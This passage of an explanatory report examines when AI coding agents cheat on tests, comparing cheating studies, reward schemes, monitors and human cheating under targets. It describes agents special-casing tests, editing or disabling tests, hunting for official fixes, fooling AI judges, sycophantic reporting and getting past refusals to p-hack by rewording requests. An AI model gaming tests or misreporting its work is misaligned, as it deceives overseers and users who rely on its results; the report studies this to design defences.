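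There was little data on long tasks to begin with. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

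OpenAI had to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

Some studies count cheating that has little to do with special-casing or test editing. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch without looking up the original source code. When they had internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent for GPT-5 mini. In nearly all of these cases, the agent had looked up the source code.

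| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *FrogNano* | Share of all runs with a confirmed attempt to cheat, even if it could not work | About 1–3% |
| *ProgramBench* | Share of tasks flagged for cheating, mostly by looking up source code | 1–36% |
| Yao and colleagues | Share of passing programs that break a requirement, for any reason | 34% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Share of conflicting SWE-bench tasks that the agent passes | 54% for GPT-5 |
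| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | Share of attempts at contradictory tasks that end in cheating | 0–100% |

The low rate in the first row and the high rates in the last two could describe the same agent. Suppose 4 percent of the tasks in an ordinary benchmark have a test that no program can pass without cheating, and an agent cheats on half of those tasks and no others. It would cheat on 2 percent of that benchmark, but on 50 percent of a benchmark of only impossible tasks. The Regents figures for near misses and for all exams differed for the same reason.

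Repeated attempts can also raise the reported cheating rate. For its software tasks, *CheatBench* (2026) counts a task as a case of cheating if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. If an agent cheats in 20 percent of its attempts and makes five independent attempts at each task, it will cheat at least once on about 67 percent of tasks.

Studies that rely on AI judges may miss many cases of cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review runs in which agents were known to have cheated. The judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent said it had kept some outdated behaviour for compatibility with older software, and the judge accepted the excuse.

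Differences in definition may also explain why studies disagree about whether better models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher cheating rates, while Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests. A weak agent can have a large gap without cheating if its features don't work together. On an impossible task, the same agent may try to cheat and fail, and the failed attempt isn't counted as cheating.

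*CheatBench* separates ability from willingness more directly, by planting clues and recording whether an agent finds them and whether it uses them. Newer models found more clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and also used a larger share of the clues they found, so they didn't cheat more only because they were better at finding opportunities. This comparison used tasks such as creative writing and identifying where a photograph was taken, so it may not apply to software tests.

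## Are coding agents more likely to cheat when few tests still fail?

Nobody seems to have published data on how agents' cheating rates vary with the number of tests still failing. The closest experiments suggest that agents cheat when they see an easy shortcut, which can happen before they have run any tests.

None of the studies in the previous section has all the data needed to compare how often agents cheat when few tests fail and when many do. In the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues, an honest program typically fails just one test. Yao and colleagues audited only programs that had passed, so they have no figures for agents that fell short and stayed honest. Zhao and colleagues compared results on visible and held-out tests, but most of their agents passed nearly all the visible ones. AI companies may well have the missing data in their training logs.

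### When does the cheating start?

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models impossible puzzles from LiveCodeBench. On the one-off puzzles, where a single expected answer is wrong, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90 attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 60. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the 120 attempts described earlier, so cheating must depend heavily on the tasks and instructions.

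Most of the cheating came early. Ghosh looked at 360 runs on one-off puzzles, including some in which the agent knew that a reviewer would read its work. The agent cheated in 55 of the 360 runs, and the median cheat came on its fourth turn. In 16 of the 55, it wrote the special case into its first program, before it had failed any tests or even run them. It could read the test file and see which answer would pass.

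Ghosh also checked whether agents cheated after a long streak of failed test runs. A randomly chosen cheating run had a longer streak than a randomly chosen non-cheating run about 52 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 percent. In a separate set of Sonnet runs, the figure was 63 percent, with a margin of error from 46 to 78 percent. When Ghosh compared runs at the same turn, both figures fell below 50 percent. The analysis was exploratory and measured streaks of failed test runs rather than the number of failing tests, but it doesn't support the idea that agents cheat only after a long struggle.

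The conflicting puzzles are better evidence about distance. A correct program should fail just one check on these too, yet the three models passed none of them in 240 attempts. Ghosh points out that a single special case can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other. The agents could have edited the test file instead, but none left an edited test in place. Sonnet's cheating rate was therefore zero on the conflicting puzzles and 43 percent on the other kind, although the shortfall was the same in both. The ease of the shortcut seems to have mattered more than the distance. But Ghosh, like Zhong and colleagues, counted only successful cheats, so these figures leave out any failed attempts to special-case a conflicting puzzle.

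In an experiment where the shortcut was to find the official fix, agents started cheating later. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave each agent three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. Nearly every model searched for the official fix, first in the project's recorded history and then in hidden storage and elsewhere on the computer. The searches failed because Gui had removed the answers beforehand. The agents typically made an honest attempt first and began searching when it stalled. They rarely searched on the easier problems.

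This doesn't show that near misses lead to cheating. The grading tests were hidden, and the agents could only read the code and propose a fix, so they couldn't know how many tests they would fail. The official fix would also solve the whole task for an agent that had made no progress. If anything, Gui's results suggest that agents cheat more when they are far from a solution, although 20 tasks are too few to say much about how cheating changes with difficulty.

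Both results make sense if agents tend to take shortcuts once they find them. Ghosh's agents could see the wrong answer as soon as they opened the test file, while Gui's had to go looking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar delay in the word-guessing game Wordle. Three models each played 20 series of ten games. They remembered earlier games in the same series and could find the hidden solution if they looked for it. They often played several games before they first cheated, and then almost always cheated again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a model that has learned where the answer is kept may just keep looking there.

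### A signal that rises with each failure

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that repeated failure changes an agent's behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion. This let them measure how active each pattern was during other tasks, or strengthen it artificially (steering).

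They tested the model on programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. For example, if every list contained evenly spaced numbers, a program could find the sum by multiplying the average of the first and last numbers by the length of the list. The model used its shortcut and passed, although the program would give wrong answers for lists without that property.

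The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering the model towards this pattern increased cheating on a set of similar tasks, while steering it towards "calm" reduced it. Anthropic stresses that these results don't show whether the model feels anything.

The steering results are good evidence that the pattern can influence cheating, but much weaker evidence about whether near misses make cheating more likely, because the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated and the researchers did not vary how many tests were failing. The pattern might even be stronger with ten failing tests than with one.

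Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the pattern represents anything like an emotion. It may instead represent an agent running out of options, a situation people happen to describe in emotional language. Peiris notes that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. That is only weak evidence against the emotional reading, since an internal state could affect a model's choices without affecting its wording.

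Peiris also discusses a case in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, tried to prove something unprovable. The desperate pattern rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Patterns for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks these changes fit a response to finding a way forward better than they fit an emotion. But a person who wrongly believed the proof was finished might feel satisfied too.

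Peiris proposes checking whether internal features linked to reward hacking become active before the desperate pattern does. If they do, the pattern is probably a by-product of the situation rather than the cause of the cheating. Under either reading, cheating should become more likely when an agent runs out of honest options, which can happen with 5 of 20 tests passing as easily as with 19.

### Do AI agents p-hack?

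An AI agent that analyses data can face a cutoff too, usually a p-value of 0.05. Studies from 2026 show that agents sometimes help people p-hack, but the studies are better evidence of how agents respond to a user's wishes than of how they respond to a near miss.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One person had asked it to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". According to the paper, Asher and colleagues found that rewording a request in this way can get past coding agents' refusals to p-hack.

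The wording of a request can also affect what an agent concludes from the same analysis. The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarizes two studies. In one, encouraging OpenAI's Codex agent to confirm published findings raised its accuracy from 62 to 74 percent on findings that could be reproduced, but lowered it from 90 to 60 percent on findings that could not. In the other, similar encouragement raised the share of verdicts favouring a hypothesis from 10 to 90 percent. The agent ran the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

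Agents with plenty of freedom in their analysis don't always use it to get a more exciting result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents carried out research projects and wrote papers about them. Seven of the 11 people asked thought the agent would p-hack or pick out favourable results, but a review of the agents' code and messages found no such behaviour. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents p-hack.

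None of these studies compared agents that had just missed significance with agents that had missed it by a lot. Researchers could test this by giving agents datasets in which the planned analysis produces a p-value of 0.06, 0.20 or 0.50. They would need to count every undisclosed extra analysis, not only those that got below 0.05. An agent starting from 0.06 usually needs fewer changes to succeed, so a count of successful p-hacking would be higher near the cutoff even if agents tried equally often whatever p-value they started from.

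### What the reward is worth at 19 tests out of 20

Cheating could also become more common late in a run for reasons that have little to do with being close to success. An agent that fixes its tests one at a time usually has only a few failures left after many attempts, so being late in a run and being close to success tend to occur together. Late cheating has at least five possible causes, the first of which is the reward that developers use in training.

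The table compares an agent that honestly passes 19 of 20 tests with one that honestly passes 5. The last two columns show how much the reward rises if the agent fakes one failing test or all of them.

| Reward scheme | Tests passed honestly | Honest reward | Gain from faking one test | Gain from faking all failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 19 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
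| Credit per test | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credit per test | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

An all-or-nothing reward alone doesn't make the gain from cheating larger when an agent is close to passing. An agent that passes 5 tests gains 1 if it fakes all the rest, the same as an agent that passes 19 gains by faking the last one.

The case for expecting more cheating when few tests still fail is even weaker if the agent can also make progress honestly. Suppose an agent that passes 19 tests has a 60 percent chance of passing them all if it keeps working honestly, and an agent that passes 5 has a 10 percent chance. A cheat that is certain to work then adds 0.4 to the first agent's expected reward and 0.9 to the second's.

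An agent usually receives no reward while it works for a user, so these sums can affect it only through habits it acquired in training. *FrogNano* shows how such habits could form. Its agent attempts each training task eight times under an all-or-nothing reward. Leaving aside a penalty for length, training then adjusts the agent according to

(score − group average) / spread of scores in the group.

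If seven honest attempts fail and one cheat passes, the average is 0.125 and the cheat gets an adjustment of about 2.5. If three honest attempts and one cheat pass, the average is 0.5 and the adjustment is only about 1. If all eight pass, training ignores the group. Successful cheating therefore gets the strongest encouragement on tasks where honest attempts fail, whether they fail by one test or by fifteen. (*FrogNano* hid its grading tests, which would have made most special-casing useless there.)

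Near misses are different because a small cheat is more likely to work. Suppose an agent in training tries to special-case every failing test, and each special case works 80 percent of the time. The whole cheat then succeeds 80 percent of the time when one test is failing, but only about 3.5 percent of the time (0.8^15) when fifteen are. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore reinforce cheating far more often after near misses, and the agent might learn to cheat mainly then.

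Telling agents what counts as success also seems to be enough to produce a lot of cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna programming problems with one faulty test. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group of agents that were not told this and belonged to teams but had seen no teammates' work. Every agent was one test short of passing, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction has a larger effect when fewer tests fail.

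### Four other reasons for late cheating

Probably the simplest reason to expect more cheating when few tests fail is that writing one special case is less work than writing fifty. This fits Ghosh's finding that agents cheated on one-off puzzles but not on conflicting ones. But it applies only when each failure needs its own fix. An agent that can edit the tests may be able to skip them all with one line, and a lookup table can cover any number of tests. The lookup table that Zhao and colleagues found replaced a real compiler that was still failing nearly half of the visible tests.

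The last failing tests may also be the hardest, or faulty. Agents tend to pass the easy tests first, and no amount of honest work will get a correct program past a faulty one. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 10 of which contain one faulty test. It finishes one test short on those 10 tasks and on 10 others. If it cheats on half of the tasks with a faulty test and on 2 percent of the rest, its cheating rate among near misses is

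(10 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.02) / 20 = 26 percent.

Its rate among larger misses is 2 percent. Closeness has no effect on cheating in this example, but it appears to make cheating thirteen times as common.

Some evidence suggests that unclear or faulty tests lead to cheating in ordinary benchmarks. All the agents in *EvilGenie* cheated far more often on problems with ambiguous instructions. In Ghosh's study, one puzzle that was meant to be solvable had a test that contradicted its instructions, and agents there also fitted their code to the test.

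Anthropic's results suggest that agents could become more likely to cheat as failed attempts accumulate. Agents can also learn about a task from failures. Vaid found that no agents cheated when they had seen no earlier work, but 14 percent did after seeing the honest code of six teammates fail. These agents had not experienced the failures themselves, so they may have concluded from their teammates' results that honest code could not pass.

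The evidence from longer runs is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents more steps to improve their programs, the gap between results on visible and held-out tests grew in several set-ups, particularly among the worst runs. But that gap can also grow without any cheating. Ghosh found no clear link between cheating and a streak of failures.

The remaining possibility is that agents learned the pattern from human text. Programmers sometimes disable the last failing test before a deadline, and people write stories about characters who cheat when they are about to win. A model trained on such text might cheat more when it reads "19 of 20 tests passed", even if its later training gave it no reason to. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns came largely from the model's initial training on text, so a model could plausibly pick up other human reactions the same way. But people also write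 about characters who cheat because they are hopelessly behind, and nobody seems to have tested which pattern models are more likely to copy.

### An experiment that could separate the reasons

Researchers could give agents a correct program and a suite of 20 tests, and alter 1, 5 or 10 of the tests at random so that the agent can pass them only by cheating. The number of failing tests would then not depend on the agent's ability or the difficulty of the task.

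They would also need to control how much work it takes to cheat. Suppose the program handles calendar dates. In one version, all the altered tests treat 2023 as a leap year. One requires February to have 29 days, another requires the year to have 366, and a third requires the wrong weekday for 1 March. The agent can pass them all by adding a single line that makes 2023 a leap year. In the other version, each altered test requires a different mistake in a different part of the program, so the agent has to write a special case for each. The two versions are identical when only one test is altered, so there are five groups to compare.

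Several details could spoil the comparison:

- The test files have to be read-only, and the grader has to use its own copy. Otherwise an agent could skip the whole suite with one edit in either version.
- Every run should start with the same instructions and the same number of earlier failed test runs, say two. The messages from those runs should give only the number of failures, so that agents with ten failures don't also have more text to read.
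- Each run needs a new conversation. When Vaid gave agents a second problem, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first one cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. With a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent.
- The researchers should record unfinished cheats as well as successful ones. An agent with ten separate failures may special-case four of them and give up. The logs also need to cover the whole run, because Ghosh found three runs in which Sonnet disabled a faulty test, ran the suite and then restored the test.

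A separate comparison would keep the number of failing tests the same and vary the number of earlier failed runs, for instance zero versus six. For each reason, the table shows what to expect if only that reason applies.

| Reason for cheating | 1 failure instead of 10, each needing its own edit | 1 failure instead of 10, one edit clears all | More earlier failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward in training | No change, because a full cheat gains 1 either way | No change | No change |
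| One special case is less work | More cheating | No change | No change |
| Last tests are the hardest or faulty | No change, because all the altered tests are faulty | No change | No change |
| Failed attempts accumulate | No change | No change | More cheating |
| Patterns learned from human text | More cheating, if models copy near-miss cheating | More cheating, if models copy near-miss cheating | More cheating, if the text links repeated failure to cheating |

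The most informative comparison would be between how often agents cheat with one failure and with ten, when a single edit clears them all. If agents still cheat more with one failure, the amount of work can't explain it, and closeness itself probably matters. If they cheat more only when each failure needs its own edit, they are more likely to be doing it because the shortcut takes little work.

Even with this design, an agent that sees ten tests treating 2023 as a leap year may decide that the instructions are out of date, whereas it would dismiss a single such test as a mistake. That could increase special-casing in the group with ten failures and hide a real near-miss effect. To check for this, the researchers could ask separate copies of the model whether the tests or the instructions are wrong, and see whether the answer depends on the number of altered tests.

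Two of the reasons predict no change anywhere in the table, so they need separate experiments. To find out whether faulty tests matter, the researchers could leave every agent with one failing test, which would be faulty for half the agents and difficult but fair for the rest. To study the reward, they could train two copies of a small model on the same tasks, one with an all-or-nothing reward and one with credit for each test passed, and then put both through the main experiment. This would also show whether training and the ease of small cheats together produce a habit of cheating after near misses.

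The experiment would need to be fairly large. To tell a cheating rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a two-sided 5 percent test, the number of runs in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 290.

The five main groups would therefore need about 1,450 runs. These have to be independent, so running 29 tasks ten times in each group would not be enough. When Ghosh repeated 20 puzzles with the same model, 16 had the same outcome as before, so a second run of the same puzzle adds little information. A better design would use about 290 different tasks, each in all five versions.

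Cost should not be an obstacle. Ghosh spent $177 on a stage of the research that included more than 900 runs, so 1,450 runs of similar length might cost a few hundred dollars. But because runs are so cheap, researchers can easily try one prompt after another until the difference they hoped for appears. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for committing to the design and analysis before anyone sees a result. For this experiment, the plan should fix the model, the exact instructions, the definition of a cheat and the number of runs.

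## Does changing the reward or the scoring reduce the cheating?

If people lie because one more unit is suddenly worth a lot, one remedy is to pay the same for every unit. In one experiment, students who earned a fixed amount per word found about as many real words as students with a goal, but made about a third as many false claims. Developers of coding agents have tried other remedies, such as watching how the agent gets its tests to pass.

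### Paying for every unit

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, urged companies to take targets out of their pay and promotion formulas and let pay rise in a straight line with results. For example, a company could pay its salespeople $10 for every unit they sell instead of a $1,000 bonus for selling 100 units.

| True sales | Pay with a bonus at 100 | Gain from inventing one sale | Pay at $10 a unit | Gain from inventing one sale |
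|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | $0 | $0 | $980 | $10 |
| 99 | $0 | $1,000 | $990 | $10 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 101 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,010 | $10 |

Straight-line pay removes the bonus for reaching the hundredth sale. But a salesperson with 101 sales, who had nothing to gain from lying under the bonus scheme, now gains $10 from every sale she invents. Jensen accepts that companies would still need good controls and heavy penalties, because overstating results would raise pay at every level of performance.

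Straight-line pay works better against managers who move real sales from one year to another. If a sale earns a manager $10 whether it is made in December or January, moving it gains almost nothing. With a target, managers who are just short have a reason to bring sales forward, and managers with no hope of reaching it have a reason to delay them and get a head start on next year. Jensen watched one manufacturer apparently do both. In September it announced that prices would rise on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order early. By November it was clear that the managers would miss their bonuses anyway, and the company announced the largest quarterly loss in its history.

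Managers also have less reason to argue for an easy target if their pay doesn't depend on it. Jensen describes a sales executive at a drinks company who predicted low demand so that he could easily beat his forecast. His region then ran out of the company's main product over a holiday.

The line does have to be straight. Suppose the bonus rises faster as results improve, so that a manager earns $10,000 at 80 percent of the target, $12,000 at 100 percent and $20,000 at 120 percent. A manager who hits the target every year earns $12,000 a year, but one who alternates between 80 and 120 percent averages $15,000.

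Jensen thinks ending this kind of gaming could raise productivity by 50 to 100 percent where it occurs. That seems very optimistic, since his main evidence is one worker's records from a machine shop, published in 1952. Also, unlike pay for sales, some rewards can't rise in a straight line with results. For example, a school can't give part of a diploma to a pupil who gets 64 marks.

A compromise is to pay in several steps, which Jensen credits to the psychologist Edwin Locke. A company could pay $100 for every ten sales instead of $1,000 for a hundred. Reaching each step would earn a tenth as much, but there would be ten steps, so more people would be just below one.

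### An experiment with three pay schemes

The anagram experiment by Cadsby and colleagues, described earlier, mainly tested Jensen's proposal. One group earned a $3.60 bonus for each round of nine words. A second group earned 40 cents a word, so nine words paid the same. A third group competed in a tournament that paid students $3.60 for each round in which they reached the 85th percentile of their session. The table counts only false claims that students made against another student's correct marking.

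| | Pay per word | Bonus for nine words | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Valid words per student, all seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| False words per student | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Students who made a false claim at least once | 25% | 46% | 26% |
| Rounds with a false claim, where lying could pay | 6% | 17% | 7% |

The difference in false words was statistically significant, while the differences in real words could easily be due to chance. The target therefore led to more lying but not more work. When the researchers counted only students whose lies could earn them money, the share of liars in the target group fell to 41 percent, and the group's lead over the others was no longer significant.

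The experiment also changed how much honest students earned. At 40 cents a word, the average student earned about $16.60 honestly. In the researchers' pilot data, only about 15 percent of rounds reached nine words, so an honest student in the target group could expect roughly $4. Some students in that group may have lied because the pay seemed unfair. The tournament provides some evidence against this explanation, because it paid honest students about as little and still produced few lies. However, the researchers ran only one session for each scheme, so something else about the sessions could have affected the results.

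A tournament has a cutoff too, but the students didn't know where it was. A student with eight words couldn't tell whether one more would earn the money, which may have reduced the temptation to cheat after a near miss. Students might also have been more reluctant to cheat a classmate out of the bonus than to take it from the researchers. Uncertain pay alone doesn't discourage cheating. In another experiment, Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos (2012), in *Cheating in the workplace*, found that random bonuses made people cheat more and had no effect on their productivity.

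Cadsby and colleagues point out that straight-line pay could, in theory, increase cheating. Suppose a student feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for lying at all, plus 30 cents' worth for each false word. If she had eight real words, she would claim a ninth to earn a $3.60 bonus for reaching nine. At a straight 40 cents a word, she wouldn't add just one false word, because she would earn 40 cents and feel 80 cents' worth of guilt. But she would add ten, because she would earn $4 and feel only $3.50 worth of guilt. If she felt 50 cents' worth of guilt for each false word, she would never lie under straight-line pay.

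Most students apparently didn't behave like the first version of this student, but one may have. One person in the group paid by the word made 38 of that group's 79 false claims, more than anyone else in the experiment.

### Should companies give up goals?

A company could instead stop setting specific goals. In 2009, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that managers should treat goals like strong medicine, used selectively and under supervision. They described companies where goals seemed to have led to disaster. For example, Sears set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The article ends with ten questions for managers to ask before setting a goal, including how it might encourage unethical behaviour.

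Locke and Latham (2009) objected to the case against goal setting in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* Their opponents quote them as dismissing that case as "largely anecdotes". Locke and Latham accepted the original anagram experiment as evidence that goals can cause cheating, but asked whether its result was typical.

In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) replied that it wasn't typical, because most experiments on goals give people no opportunity to cheat. This is a good answer, since hundreds of studies showing that goals improve performance provide little evidence about cheating if nobody in them could cheat. They also said that anecdotes can't prove a cause, but researchers can use them to decide what to study.

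But *Goals Gone Wild* made the stronger claim, stated flatly, that goal setting motivates unethical behaviour. Its main experimental evidence was the anagram experiment. A list of scandals doesn't show how many companies had the same sort of goals and no trouble.

The two sides disagree less about pay. Jensen quotes Locke's advice to "Motivate by goals but reward by performance", which would let a company keep its goal of 100 sales and pay $10 for each sale. Chao and Larkin's finding that targets alone cause little cheating supports this advice, but their results for higher pay suggest that the rate per unit shouldn't be set too high. The evidence against large bonuses for results that nobody checks is stronger than the evidence against goals in general.

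Another option is to keep the goal but change its purpose. *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, a Science Trends article by one of the researchers, describes studies of employees and students with different kinds of goals. In some, everyone had the same numerical goal, but the researchers told one group that they cared about learning and development instead of the outcome. This group reportedly cheated substantially less and performed just as well. Harder goals led to more cheating when people were working for an outcome, but not when they were working to learn.

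This sounds as if it would cost a company almost nothing, but the article gives no figures for the size of the effect. A company might also find it hard to persuade staff that it cares about their development if it still pays them only when they reach the goal. Ordóñez and colleagues write that goals specifying what someone should learn have a different problem, because managers may struggle to decide how much learning to ask for.

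### Four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, examines four ways to reward coding agents in training.

| Reward | Tasks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing test result | Fixing problems in existing software | How the agent passed, and any requirement without a test |
| AI judge with a checklist | Building web pages | Faults that appear only when someone uses the page, unless the judge tries it out |
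| Users' replies | Everyday work with a coding assistant | Most of what users think, because 77 percent of replies are neutral |
| AI agent that tests the program | Building whole projects | Bugs that the evaluating agent overlooks or excuses |

The team added a monitor to the first reward. It records the agent's commands, internet use and edits, and reduces the reward when they match a list of known ways of cheating. After each stage of training, another AI agent searches recent runs for new ones to add to the list. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

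| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two. With the monitor, the agent solved many more problems without apparent cheating, but a developer who looked only at passes would think the monitor had made the agent worse.

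The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor to train the agent and to count the cheating. An agent could score well by learning to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Held-out tests or an independent reviewer would be a better check. It also isn't clear how much the monitor reduced special-casing, because most of the paper's examples of what it looks for are ways of finding the official fix, such as opening the original code change online.

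The team also filtered out tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Such tasks can leave an agent with no honest way to pass. The filter improved the trained agent's results on two of three benchmarks, but the team didn't measure whether it reduced cheating.

The other rewards had different weaknesses. When an AI judge read the code for a web page and looked at screenshots, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser didn't have this problem. Evaluating agents sometimes read a program without running it, or repaired its bugs before scoring it. With the team's best instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs on 67 percent of tasks. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 60 percent.

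The paper concludes that no single reward is enough, because none is cheap to run, hard to game and a full measure of what the user wants. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only part of what the user wants. AI judges are also cheap and can assess more of it, but agents learn to exploit them. Human experts judge quality well and are hard to game, but there are too few of them to review every training run. The paper also argues that developers must keep improving the reward, because a more capable agent will find weaknesses that an earlier one missed. That seems right, although the team tested each reward on different tasks, so the results don't show which works best.

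### Partial credit and honest failure

The closest equivalent of Jensen's straight-line pay is giving agents credit for each test they pass, so that they gain much less by faking the last one. But agents can still game a score that rises gradually, as the web-page judge shows.

Partial credit may also reduce cheating less than the smaller gain from cheating suggests. The training formula described earlier divides each agent's lead over the group average by the spread of scores. Suppose seven agents honestly pass 19 of 20 tests and an eighth fakes the last one. The eighth agent's lead is smaller than it would be with an all-or-nothing reward, but the spread is smaller in the same proportion, so its adjustment is still about 2.5.

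Partial credit helps when the group's results vary more. If four agents honestly pass 19 tests, three honestly pass 5 and one passes 20 by cheating, the cheating agent gets an adjustment of about 0.8 and the agents that passed 19 get about 0.7. With an all-or-nothing reward, the cheating agent would still get 2.5, and all the honest agents would get the same negative adjustment. But partial credit can also give an agent most of the reward for a program that doesn't work, especially if many of the tests passed before the agent started.

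Developers could also reward agents for admitting failure. GPT-5 cheated much less in the impossible-task experiments when it could stop and ask for help, but that experiment didn't change its training. In *The Verification Horizon*, an AI judge scored an agent's communication on failed tasks 26.5 percent higher after the agent was trained on users' feedback. That improvement could include more honest reports of failure, but the judge didn't measure honesty separately.

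A reward for honesty won't be enough to prevent cheating if cheats aren't caught. Suppose an agent can't pass the tests honestly, and a successful cheat earns 1, the same as an honest pass. An honest report of failure would have to earn more than 1, which would make failing better than passing. If a monitor catches 80 percent of cheats and those earn nothing, cheating earns 0.2 on average, and a reward of 0.3 for an honest report would be enough.

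Even this smaller reward could encourage agents to give up too early or to blame the tests for their own mistakes. To avoid this, developers could plant faulty tests in some training tasks and reward a report only when it correctly identifies one, since they would know which reports were true.

### Which remedies work near the cutoff?

Companies and schools can also check more results. Cadsby and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of people who claim to have reached a target. If the bonus is $3.60 and the company audits one claim in five, a fine of $14.40 on top of losing the bonus would cancel the average gain from lying. Auditing only the narrowest successes would be cheaper, but liars could avoid being audited by claiming a little more. Cadsby and colleagues also warn that an official penalty may make people feel less guilty about cheating.

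| Remedy | How it could reduce cheating | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pay or partial credit | Lowers the gain from crossing the line | Rewards overstatement at every level |
| Goals for learning | Makes crossing the line matter less | May not work if pay still depends on the number |
| Random audits | Raise the chance of discovery | Take time and may weaken guilt |
| Independent grading in New York | Removed teachers' opportunity | Some pupils didn't graduate |
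| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Raised the risk of false accounts | Extra checks, and legal ways to adjust profit remain |
| Hidden tests | Remove the opportunity to target known tests | Agents can't learn from their errors |
| Read-only tests | Remove the opportunity to edit tests | Agents can still special-case them |
| Monitoring agents | Raises the chance of discovery and lowers the gain | Needs constant updating |
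| Reward for admitting failure | Makes honesty pay better | May encourage agents to give up |

A remedy can reduce cheating overall without reducing it near the cutoff. Suppose people cheat in 40 of 100 near misses and in 30 of 300 larger misses. A remedy that stopped all the cheating after larger misses but none after near misses would cut the total from 70 cases to 40.

In theory, paying students per word instead of giving a bonus for reaching a goal should reduce cheating most among those just below the goal. With a $3.60 bonus for nine words, a student who falsely claims nine gains $3.60, whether they have eight words or three. At 40 cents a word, the same false claim gains 40 cents for the student with eight words and $2.40 for the student with three. Random audits, by contrast, reduce the average gain equally for both students.

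The evidence on cheating near a cutoff is strongest for New York's independent grading, because Dee and colleagues measured score inflation near the cutoff directly and found that it almost disappeared. The totals from the pay experiment and the Qwen monitor can't show whether cheating fell near a cutoff. Cadsby and colleagues could check by comparing how often students with exactly eight valid words claimed more than eight under each pay scheme. The Qwen team would need to compare cheating rates with and without the monitor by the number of tests still failing.
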